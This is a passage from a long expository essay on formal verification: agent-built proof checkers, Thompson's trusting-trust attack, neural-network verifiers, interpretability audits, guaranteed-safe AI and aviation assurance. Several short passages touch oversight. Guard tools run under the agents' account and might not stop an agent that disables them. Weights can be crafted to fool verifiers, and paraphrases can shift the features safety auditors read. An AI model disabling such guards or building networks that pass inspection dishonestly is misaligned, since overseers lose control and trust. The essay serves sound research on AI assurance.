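3. Agents write a checker in Isabelle and prove that it accepts a certificate only if the claim is true. Other agents write a faster one in Rust and verify it with Verus.
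4. A separate agent repeats every build and test from a clean start.
5. A manifest lists whatever remains trusted and gives a reason for each item.

The fast checkers made the reasoning circular because their own proofs relied on z3. Philipp therefore extended z3 to produce certificates, and the farm checked every answer z3 had given about the checkers. With some example programs included, there were 3,726 queries from 20 packages, and the farm certified all of them. Two checkers accepted 3,710, and the other 16 went through a separate process with only one checker. The run took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the original verification.

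The perfect score is weak evidence of how the farm would handle other people's code, because three of the packages were its own checkers and the other 17 were examples from the project itself.

The independent reviews are better evidence for the method. Agents had written formal rules for the language that Verus uses just before it creates a query. Four of six reviews found errors in these rules, although the farm's own tests had all passed each time. One of the errors let a false claim pass every check.

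The manifest also shows how much the project still takes on trust. A person has to read about 5,100 lines of specifications, compared with almost 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. But the trusted base also includes up to 8,500 lines of code for reading files and reporting results, which no person has reviewed. Philipp relies on tests and second implementations for this code. When agents planted 18 errors in one file reader, its original tests missed 15, but new tests catch all 18.

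Six deliberate changes to the code that reports the verdict all passed verification at first, although each could make a correct checker print the wrong answer. The agents then extended the proofs to cover the choice of verdict, but the final printing is still trusted without proof.

When Philipp tested the farm with planted defects, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary tools that protect specifications and enforce the rules had six gaps, which he fixed. These tools still run under the same user account as the agents they restrict, so they might not stop an agent that tries to disable them. Almost all the agents use the same AI model, so they may miss the same errors.

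The farm still relies on Verus to translate Rust correctly, and the version it uses has three known bugs that can let a false statement pass. To avoid them, the farm also requires each certificate to pass a checker that doesn't depend on Verus.

### Can a proof answer Thompson's argument?

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the Unix co-creator Ken Thompson argued that reading source code cannot reveal a corrupted compiler. His example used a C compiler that was itself written in C:

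1. Someone changes the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. They add a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. They compile this source once, install the result and restore the original source.

The source of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler is still corrupted. If anyone uses it to rebuild the compiler from the clean source, it adds both changes to the new compiler. Reviewers could read every line of the source without finding anything wrong.

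A proof about source code also depends on the compiler that builds the code. CompCert's theorem is about the compiler's source code in Rocq, but people run a program built by the OCaml compiler. A corrupted OCaml compiler could turn even fully proved source code into a version of CompCert that inserts secret passwords into the programs it compiles.

For a given program, a proof about the final machine code answers the argument. If the specification allows a login only when the password matches the stored one, a login program that also accepts a secret password violates it. A sound checker will therefore reject any attempted proof that it meets the specification, whichever compiler produced the program. The proof about seL4's binary gives this assurance for the functions it covers.

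Some of Thompson's problem remains, because the proof checker is also a compiled program. The farm's two kinds of checker go through different compilers, so one corrupted compiler would affect only one kind of checker. Another checker, cake_lpr, has a correctness proof that extends to its machine code. It took about eight times as long as the farm's fast checker on the same certificates.

Neither approach protects against a corrupted operating system or processor, and Thompson pointed out that his trick would also work in an assembler, a loader or microcode. Someone also has to confirm that the bytes on the machine are the ones the proof covers.

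The specification must also rule out the hidden behaviour. One of the farm's specifications requires only that a checker never accept a false certificate, so a checker that secretly rejected some good certificates would satisfy it.

### A checklist for claims of "verified"

| Question | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|
| What is the theorem about? | The exact source or binary, and a way to confirm that it is the one in use |
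| Who controlled the specification? | A named reviewer, and no changes by the author of the proof after the review |
| What happened to the code after the proof? | A list of every later tool, with its version, its options and the evidence for it |
| Does the proof use axioms or skip any steps? | A complete list, with a reason for each |
| Which checker accepted the proof? | Its version, its known bugs and the result from an independent checker |
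| Did a solver supply any answers? | Certificates that a verified checker accepted against the original problem |
| What does the model assume about memory, disks, networks and the processor? | Tests of those assumptions on the real system |
| Would the process notice a mistake? | Results from planting errors in the code, the specification and the unproved parts |
| Can someone else repeat the check? | All the files and instructions needed to run it on another machine |

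## Judging trained neural networks by proof and by inspection

An analyst who finds an unexpected branch in compiled flight software can look for the source line or compiler behavior that produced it. A single weight in a trained neural network has no such origin, because training adjusted all the weights together until the network's outputs fit the training examples.

A network consists of many small units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The program that does this arithmetic can be a few short loops, so a single input may execute every instruction and take every branch both ways. One test could then reach the coverage targets of DO-178C while revealing almost nothing about the network's behaviour, because that behaviour depends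 on the weights, which the program treats as data.

Proving that a network is correct requires a complete specification of its task, but a task such as recognizing pedestrians has none, and "behaves well" is even vaguer. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties that they can state exactly.

### Bounding the output over a region of inputs

Most of these properties require that, for every input in some region, the output stays within some limit. For example, the network must still classify a photo of a stop sign as "stop sign" if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its full range. The region contains far too many images to test one by one. A verifier tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, but it may run out of time before it does either.

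An attempted proof can fail even when the network meets its specification. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with two neurons, where x lies between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 2. The actual maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive at the same time. If the specification allows outputs up to 1.5, the network satisfies it, but the bound of 2 is too loose to prove this.

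For f(x) to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first part and −1 in the second. Someone who notices that only one part can be active at a time can see that f(x) is the distance of x from zero, so its true maximum is 1.

A verifier can find this bound without the insight. One way is to split the region at 0. When x is at least 0, the second part is zero and f(x) = x. When x is at most 0, the first part is zero and f(x) = −x. Neither exceeds 1. The other way is to replace each part with a straight line that is never below it, using (x + 1)/2 for the first and (1 − x)/2 for the second. The sum of these lines is exactly 1, because x cancels.

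| x | ReLU(x) | Line above it | ReLU(−x) | Line above it | f(x) | Sum of the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting gives an exact answer if it finishes, but every neuron that might be either active or inactive can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, the number of cases could reach 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Approximating with straight lines takes little computation but usually gives loose bounds. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, call exact methods complete and approximate ones incomplete. Incomplete methods handle larger networks but can raise false alarms. The strongest current tools combine the two, splitting a region only where the straight-line bounds are too loose.

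### From ACAS Xu to image classifiers

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each advisory. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

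Four of the properties are checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 cases. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the desired property fails in about a quarter of the cases.

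The competition covers much larger networks too. These are the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers chosen partly for hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |
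| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty of a proof doesn't depend only on the network's size. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the properties to be proved allow only one pixel to change, which makes them easier to prove. The transformers are tiny but much harder to verify, because their arithmetic is harder to enclose between straight lines. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result deserves caution, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared everything safe would look perfect. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

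Most of the image proofs show only that small changes to one particular photo don't change the network's answer. To summarize a whole network, researchers count the test images that it classifies correctly and provably still classifies correctly after any small change. For one network in the competition, trained to make such proofs easier, this figure was 66%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%. A similar network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, had an ordinary accuracy of only 57%. Airbus similarly gave up performance for easier verification when it switched off its compiler's optimizations.

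Relying on a verifier's proof also means trusting the verifier, and eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the competition returned at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. An early prototype returned 955 such answers, and the fourth-placed tool returned 94. The winner's only error came on a benchmark that its own team had designed with hidden counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no errors, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote it from informal instructions. The evidence for its reliability comes from testing, and there is no proof that the tool is correct. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a checkable certificate for each claim that no counterexample exists.

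### When rounding undoes a proof

Many verifiers model a network using exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. Suppose one neuron adds 16,777,216 to its input x and the next subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic the output equals x, so if x is between 0 and 1.5, a verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart. An input of 1.2 gives 16,777,217.2, which the processor rounds to 16,777,218, so the output is 2, above the proven limit.

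Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a weight, but someone who wants a bad network to pass inspection could put it there. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs to ordinary trained networks that broke robustness claims from a complete verifier. They also deliberately constructed networks whose weights made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

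Competition organizers have struggled with the same mismatch. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved the property and the other refuted it. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it violated the property with no tolerance. The organizers run each counterexample in a fixed version of a standard program, which makes the verdict repeatable. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on how a particular program does the arithmetic. A certifier therefore needs a proof that allows for rounding on the actual hardware, or a margin large enough to absorb it.

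### Why proofs about language models are still so limited

Language models pose a verification problem that image classifiers do not. A small change to a pixel gives a very similar picture, but words can't be changed by small amounts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of the filters that screen requests to language models, points out that text lacks the convenient regions around an input that image verifiers use. It adds that approximation errors build up across a model's attention layers, which combine information from different words, until the bounds are too loose to be informative.

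Testing a language model on every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) observes that a verifier treating the model as a black box may, in the worst case, need to query it on every sequence. A proof is practical only if someone can describe the set of inputs by rules and the verifier can use that description.

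One competition benchmark gets around this by verifying only the last, small step. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Researchers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing all their numbers. Two tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

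Dolcetti and colleagues object that most verified networks are far simpler than the ones people use, such as language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that formal tools so far work only on small networks, and that common methods of training models to behave well provide no provable guarantee. However, it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

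### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

In the two-neuron example, understanding the network lowered the bound from 2 to 1. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried the same approach on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's trained weights what procedure it carries out. The researchers trained 151 copies of the transformer to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

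The trained networks use a simple method. They give each number a share of attention that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, then copy the number with the largest share. For the inputs 12, 30, 5 and 29, about 77% of the attention goes to 30 and nearly all the rest to 29.

The goal was to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. This toy network has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. That gives the exact accuracy but takes by far the most work, and it would be impossible for a network with longer inputs.

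A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of its inputs. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, to cover the list 40, 7, 12, 30, it is enough to check lists such as 40, 7, 7, 30 and 40, 12, 12, 30, which contain at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the pattern of attention and treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

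| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for tightening sums | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The later proofs save relatively little more computation, and their bounds are much weaker. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to rely on more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave better bounds for the same amount of computation.

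The explanation serves the same purpose here as the guessed mapping in a translation validator. If the explanation is wrong, the proved bound on accuracy will be low but still true. Someone accepting the network can therefore rely on the bound without understanding or agreeing with the explanation.

The method's main obstacle is small leftover errors. An explanation never accounts for all of a network's arithmetic, and the proof must hold even if the unexplained remainders combine in the worst possible way. When the researchers separately simplified four of the matrices in one calculation, the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out in practice.

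Later work has confirmed the idea on other small tasks but has not removed this obstacle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks trained on operations such as combining two rearrangements of four or five objects. Its fuller explanation of these networks gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

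*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. It starts with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's internal activity as a short list of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning this description into a proof, and tests it mainly on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The recipe gives meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the complete model. The main obstacle is features that affect the same neuron at the same time. After the crosscoder was retrained to avoid such overlaps, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of that layer's contribution to the model's performance, compared with 10% before.

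### Reading a large model through a replacement

Most people who inspect large models want to find out what a model is computing, not to prove anything about it. They might check, for instance, whether it detects that a request concerns a dangerous pathogen. Single neurons are a poor guide because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a replacement network that imitates part of the model using features that each have one recognizable meaning. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the model's internal numbers at one layer from a few active features, and a transcoder imitates a layer's calculation. Another language model then labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it.

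Inspecting trained networks has produced specific findings about real models, such as a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and a mechanism for base-10 addition, but the findings are patchy. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced computations through a replacement for one of its commercial models and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that methods for tracing the original model directly do not yet scale to the most capable language models, so the results depend on how closely the replacement matches the original.

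Plausible labels are weak evidence of a match. Ladner and Althoff cite one study in which autoencoders trained on random, untrained models got labelling scores similar to those from trained models. In another study they cite, two autoencoders learned different features from the same model and data.

A network may have more than one provably faithful explanation. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a toy network with two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose combined output always equals x₂. The first component alone computes x₂. But the second computes x₁ and the fourth computes "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", and combining those two also gives x₂. Both explanations match the network on every input, and neither contains an unnecessary part. A reviewer therefore can't decide from matching outputs alone which one describes the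 network's real method.

Hadad and colleagues also developed a way to prove that a circuit, a small part of a network, gives nearly the same outputs as the whole. They join the two into one network with a shared input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. The validators that run a source program and its compiled version side by side work similarly. In tests on image classifiers, tiny changes to the input made circuits found by ordinary sampling give different outputs from the full network.

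### Do the features survive a paraphrase?

Ladner and Althoff's paper, from September 2026, applies similar methods to language models. Its opening example is a sentence about growing a culture. The features for that sentence concern pathogens, and a safety auditor reading them would block the request. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would allow the request.

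The researchers measured how often this kind of change happens by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after rewording. Their score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages across layers for some of the models.

| Model and replacement | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Rephrased by an AI model |
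|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The results vary too much for a general verdict on either kind of replacement. They also don't separate errors in the replacement from changes in the model's own response to the new wording. GPT-2, for example, changed its predicted next word for 21% of the rewordings that swapped one word for a synonym. All of these models are small and some are old, so the scores may not carry over to the largest models.

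To isolate the replacement's own error, Ladner and Althoff prove an upper limit on how far its output can be from the original layer's output at any point in a region around a sentence. Adversarial attacks give a lower limit on the largest difference by finding points where the outputs differ. Both limits grow in GPT-2's later layers, so the poor match there is not merely the result of a loose proof.

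Training the replacement with the verifier in mind cut the proved limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. The new version also used 81% fewer features at a time, which makes it easier to read. Even so, the researchers could prove survival under every change in the region for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. To combine them into a proof about the whole model, each layer's outputs would have to stay inside the region checked for the next layer. At the layer in question, that region is still about five times too small. A faithful replacement could also lack a feature for what an auditor is looking for.

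Today's feature readings are useful for raising suspicions when someone is deciding whether to accept a large model. If a feature for pathogens becomes active, there is reason to examine the request more closely, but an inactive feature is poor evidence that the request is harmless.

### Proving safety against a model of the world

The proofs so far concern a network's outputs, but people mostly care about the consequences of those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of approaches that would cover the consequences too. Each needs a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability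 of failure.

Suppose a car with an automatic brake travels at 15 metres per second, the system takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car covers 7.5 metres before braking and 18.75 metres while braking, a total of 26.25 metres. If its sensors always detect a stationary obstacle from at least 30 metres away, a short proof shows that the car stops in time.

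On ice the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need almost 64 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover icy roads. The developers could include ice in the world model, since the proposal recommends cautious overestimates of what might happen, but the same calculation would then limit the car to 10 metres per second, even on a dry day. If they also allow for obstacles that appear directly in front of the car, no speed can be proved safe.

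The main objection to the proposal is that a guarantee may fail in practice if the world model leaves things out, while a model that includes everything may permit no useful system. People are especially hard to model because a system's effects depend on how they respond to it. Learning the world model from data doesn't avoid the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of learned models that predict the results of actions, warns that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe, because errors in its observations or memory can lead to unsafe decisions.

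Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model only needs enough detail for the specification and the intended use. The brake's model needs to include speed, grip and distance, but not why pedestrians cross roads. Developers can also use probabilities where they have good data and assume the worst case elsewhere. They can have the car measure its grip and slow down when an assumption stops holding.

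The other objection is that nobody can write the specification. This objection is strongest for a demand such as "do no harm". For the car, developers can avoid defining a pedestrian by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from any object. They can then work out from that rule what the vision network must detect, and how early. They still need evidence that the network does detect objects at 30 metres, and no current verifier can prove that for every street scene.

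The replies are convincing for systems with a narrow task and physics that engineers understand. They are much weaker for a general-purpose language model, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. No one has a world model that covers those effects, and a better verifier would not provide one.

### What aviation regulators ask of a trained network

Aviation has to deal with unintended function, meaning behaviour that no requirement specifies. Tracing code to requirements can expose it in ordinary software, but in a neural network it may be spread across weights that also produce the intended behaviour, leaving no separate piece to find and remove.

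The European regulator, EASA, has responded with what it calls learning assurance. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, control the training process, and verify the trained model's performance and stability. Developers can still trace requirements to data and to tests of the finished model, but need not explain individual weights.

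The concept paper was non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation. It was still a draft when the consultation began.

Proofs can supply part of the evidence. Collins Aerospace, which studied formal methods for learning assurance with EASA, contributed three networks to the verification competition. They estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, based on a series of sensor readings. The properties check that

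- small errors in the readings do not change the estimate too much;
- the estimate moves in the right direction when the readings shift steadily one way;
- readings within certain ranges give an estimate within an expected range.

Seven tools settled all 62 cases, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. A counterexample gives engineers a specific set of readings for which the network misbehaves, much as an untraceable branch gives them specific code to question. But the first two kinds of property apply only near particular test inputs, so even if all these proofs succeeded, unwanted behaviour could remain elsewhere unless one of the range checks covered it.

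## Deciding where people must still understand the artifact

Once an artifact has been accepted, engineers will have to change it, someone may discover that its requirements left something out, investigators may examine it after an accident, and people may ask why it produced a decision about them. A proof of correctness can make this work easier but is not a substitute for it. For each task, people may need to read the artifact itself, or they may only need to read the specification and have a machine prove a new version correct.

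Nobody fully understands a large software system, so Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, asks what each person has to know to do their own job. His paper is about the security of AI agents, but the list applies more widely:

| Person | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Developer | What changed, why, and which assumptions the change relies on |
| Operator | What the system is doing now, and how to intervene |
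| Incident responder | What happened, what state the system is in, and what anyone can still do |
| Auditor | Which claims the developers make, on what evidence and within what limits |
| Person affected | Which decision affected them, and how to contest it |

A proof mainly helps the auditor.

### Does anyone have to read the proof?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) makes the best-known case for reading. It argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, retell it in their own words, generalize it and use it. Even so, mistakes can survive for years. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

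"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that program proofs don't get the scrutiny mathematicians give to proofs of theorems, because nobody would willingly read 20,000 lines of tedious steps about a 300-line program. It called believing such a proof "a pure act of faith". It also predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone ever built one, would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program.

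Both arguments have become less convincing. CompCert and the seL4 kernel are real programs with machine-checked proofs, and the four-colour theorem now has one too. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, answer the point about reading with a comparison from 1979. Nobody reads the object code a compiler produces either. People trust the compiler, and on this view they can trust a proof checker in the same way.

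Even in mathematics, people cannot always check a proof by reading it. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, relied on extensive computation. After three years, the referees believed the proof was correct but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then led a project that finished checking it by machine in 2014.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied to the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, thought that it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. Several of the observations still hold:

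- The step from what people want to a formal specification is always informal. Asperti and colleagues accept this, and say that a correctness argument needs both the formal and the informal part.
- A proof is worth little if the program and its specification come from the same place. When a program fails, developers often adjust one to fit the other. AI systems that write specifications after seeing the code have the same problem.
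- Specifications for real systems can be huge. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill.

Reading the specification instead of the code works only if the specification is much shorter. It was much shorter in Philipp's verification farm, but it might not be for a payroll system.

De Millo and colleagues also worried that people who believe a program is proved correct will remove its safety margins. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling errors, because verified programs were not supposed to have any. A proof is a poor reason to drop such safeguards, since they protect against the situations that the proof's assumptions exclude.

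Mathematicians are having a version of this argument about proofs that AI systems produce. Harris (2026), who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, makes the same point in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls proofs only the residue of mathematical work. The mathematician Jim Portegies, quoted in Scientific American, adds a practical complaint that technology companies often keep key details private. The methods behind Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

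A checked theorem is no less true when people can't understand its proof, but mathematicians lose the chance to use its idea elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues describe how hardly anyone understood a technique called forcing when Paul Cohen introduced it in 1964. Others restated it in more familiar terms and found new uses for it, and it became routine material for graduate students.

I think the argument only partly applies to engineering. Drivers want their brakes to work, and a proof that nobody understands serves them as well as an elegant one. But understanding matters to the engineers who have to design the next brake.

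### Does a proof cover the physical machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a second objection in *Program verification* (1988). Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is an abstract structure, but it cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs a program. Fetzer concluded that no completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was possible, even in theory.

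The article caused an uproar. One group of computer scientists protested in *Editorial Process Verification* that verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Others argued that if engineers model a computer down to its logic gates, the gap between the model and the machine is small enough to ignore. A physical gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but denying any relation between the two would also make physics impossible.

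I think Barwise gives the right answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, his 1989 review of the dispute. The theorem is about a mathematical model, and it holds for the machine to the extent that the model fits. This is true of all applied mathematics, and computers suit it better than most things do because people built them and know how they work. He also warns against forgetting the difference between the model and the machine. That difference matters when a model is incomplete, as one of CompCert's processor models was.

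So machine checking cannot refute Fetzer's argument, but that argument gives no reason to prefer a readable artifact. A faulty memory chip will corrupt a program just as easily whether or not people understand it. Either way, the remedy is to test the real hardware, which aviation rules already require.

### Noticing a missing requirement

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but many may not know the tool leaves it out. Rudin argues that a transparent model would make the omission obvious. It would, but so would a one-page list of the tool's inputs, and nobody would have to read the model.

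Some omissions are much harder to find without looking inside the system. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as safer than average. The data supported this because hospitals usually send such patients straight to intensive care, which lowers their risk of dying. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would put patients with asthma in danger.

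Before seeing this result, hardly anyone would have thought to write the requirement that asthma must never lower the estimated risk. A person reading a simple model with a weight for each condition can see the problem at once. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

Once somebody has noticed the problem, though, they can specify that adding asthma to a patient's record must never lower the estimate. A verifier can then try to prove that the model meets this requirement, much as the Collins Aerospace benchmark checks that estimates move in the right direction. People may not need a readable model to enforce the requirement, even though they needed one to discover it. The proof would not show whether some other condition had a similar problem.

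### Do people catch more errors in a model they can read?

Readability helps only if readers notice what is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a simple model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

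The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, which works well for ordinary apartments. The last apartment in the test was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it far too highly.

| Question | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Could people predict what the model would say? | Best with a visible formula that used two facts |
| Did they follow its good predictions more closely? | No significant difference between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one |
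| Did they correct its price for the odd apartment? | Those who saw the formula corrected it less |

The second experiment repeated the first with prices ten times lower and got much the same results. In both, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output, and people who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst. On average, those who saw either formula were worse at catching the model's biggest mistake than those who saw no formula.

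Information overload seems to be the reason that seeing the formula made participants worse at correcting the model's mistake. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

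These results suggest two easy improvements to any review. Reviewers can write down what they expect before they open the artifact, and a tool can flag unusual cases. But the experiments are weak evidence about professional inspection. The participants were members of the public who earned a few dollars and judged one price after another. Nobody asked them whether the model was fit for use, and an analyst with an hour might well have looked at the bathroom figure and predicted the failure.

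Expert inspection has a mixed record too. Readers missed Bentley's averaging bug, and AdaCore's analysts missed the sign error in their requirement. But the person who reviewed AI-written specifications for Wang, Yuan and colleagues found errors that the proof attempts had not revealed. Inspection is worthwhile because it finds kinds of errors that proofs cannot, but it is much less useful as evidence that no errors remain.

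### Changing code that nobody understands

The averaging function (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) shifted right by one) rounds down. If its users now want it to round up, a developer who doesn't understand the formula might add 1 to the result, which is wrong whenever a + b is even. The correct formula is (a OR b) − ((a XOR b) shifted right by one), where OR keeps the binary digits that are 1 in at least one of the numbers.

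| a and b | Average, rounded up | Old formula plus 1 | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 101 | 151 | 151 | 151 |
| 200 and 100 | 150 | 151 | 150 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The new formula works because a + b = 2 × (a OR b) − (a XOR b), but the developer doesn't have to know that. They only have to change "down" to "up" in the specification, let a tool or an AI system look for a new formula, and check the proof. The careless edit would fail the same proof requirement.

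De Millo and colleagues thought verification would fail because programs change. A proof about one program might not hold for a version that differed by one line, and nobody would spend years proving each new version. Automation has weakened this objection considerably. Farchi could add a feature to his bank program without changing its main proof, and Trivet proves many small compiler transformations correct within minutes. Verification can still be demanding, as LARK's proofs of fused kernels showed, but it now mostly takes computing time rather than years of human work.

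A harder problem is behaviour that users depend on but nobody specified. A program that sorts employees by age may happen to list people of the same age alphabetically. If an AI system rewrites it, the new version may provably satisfy the specification but list them in a different order, breaking a report that relied on the alphabetical order. Someone who read the old code might have noticed this ordering. Developers can also run both versions on real data, or use the old program as the specification, though that preserves its bugs.

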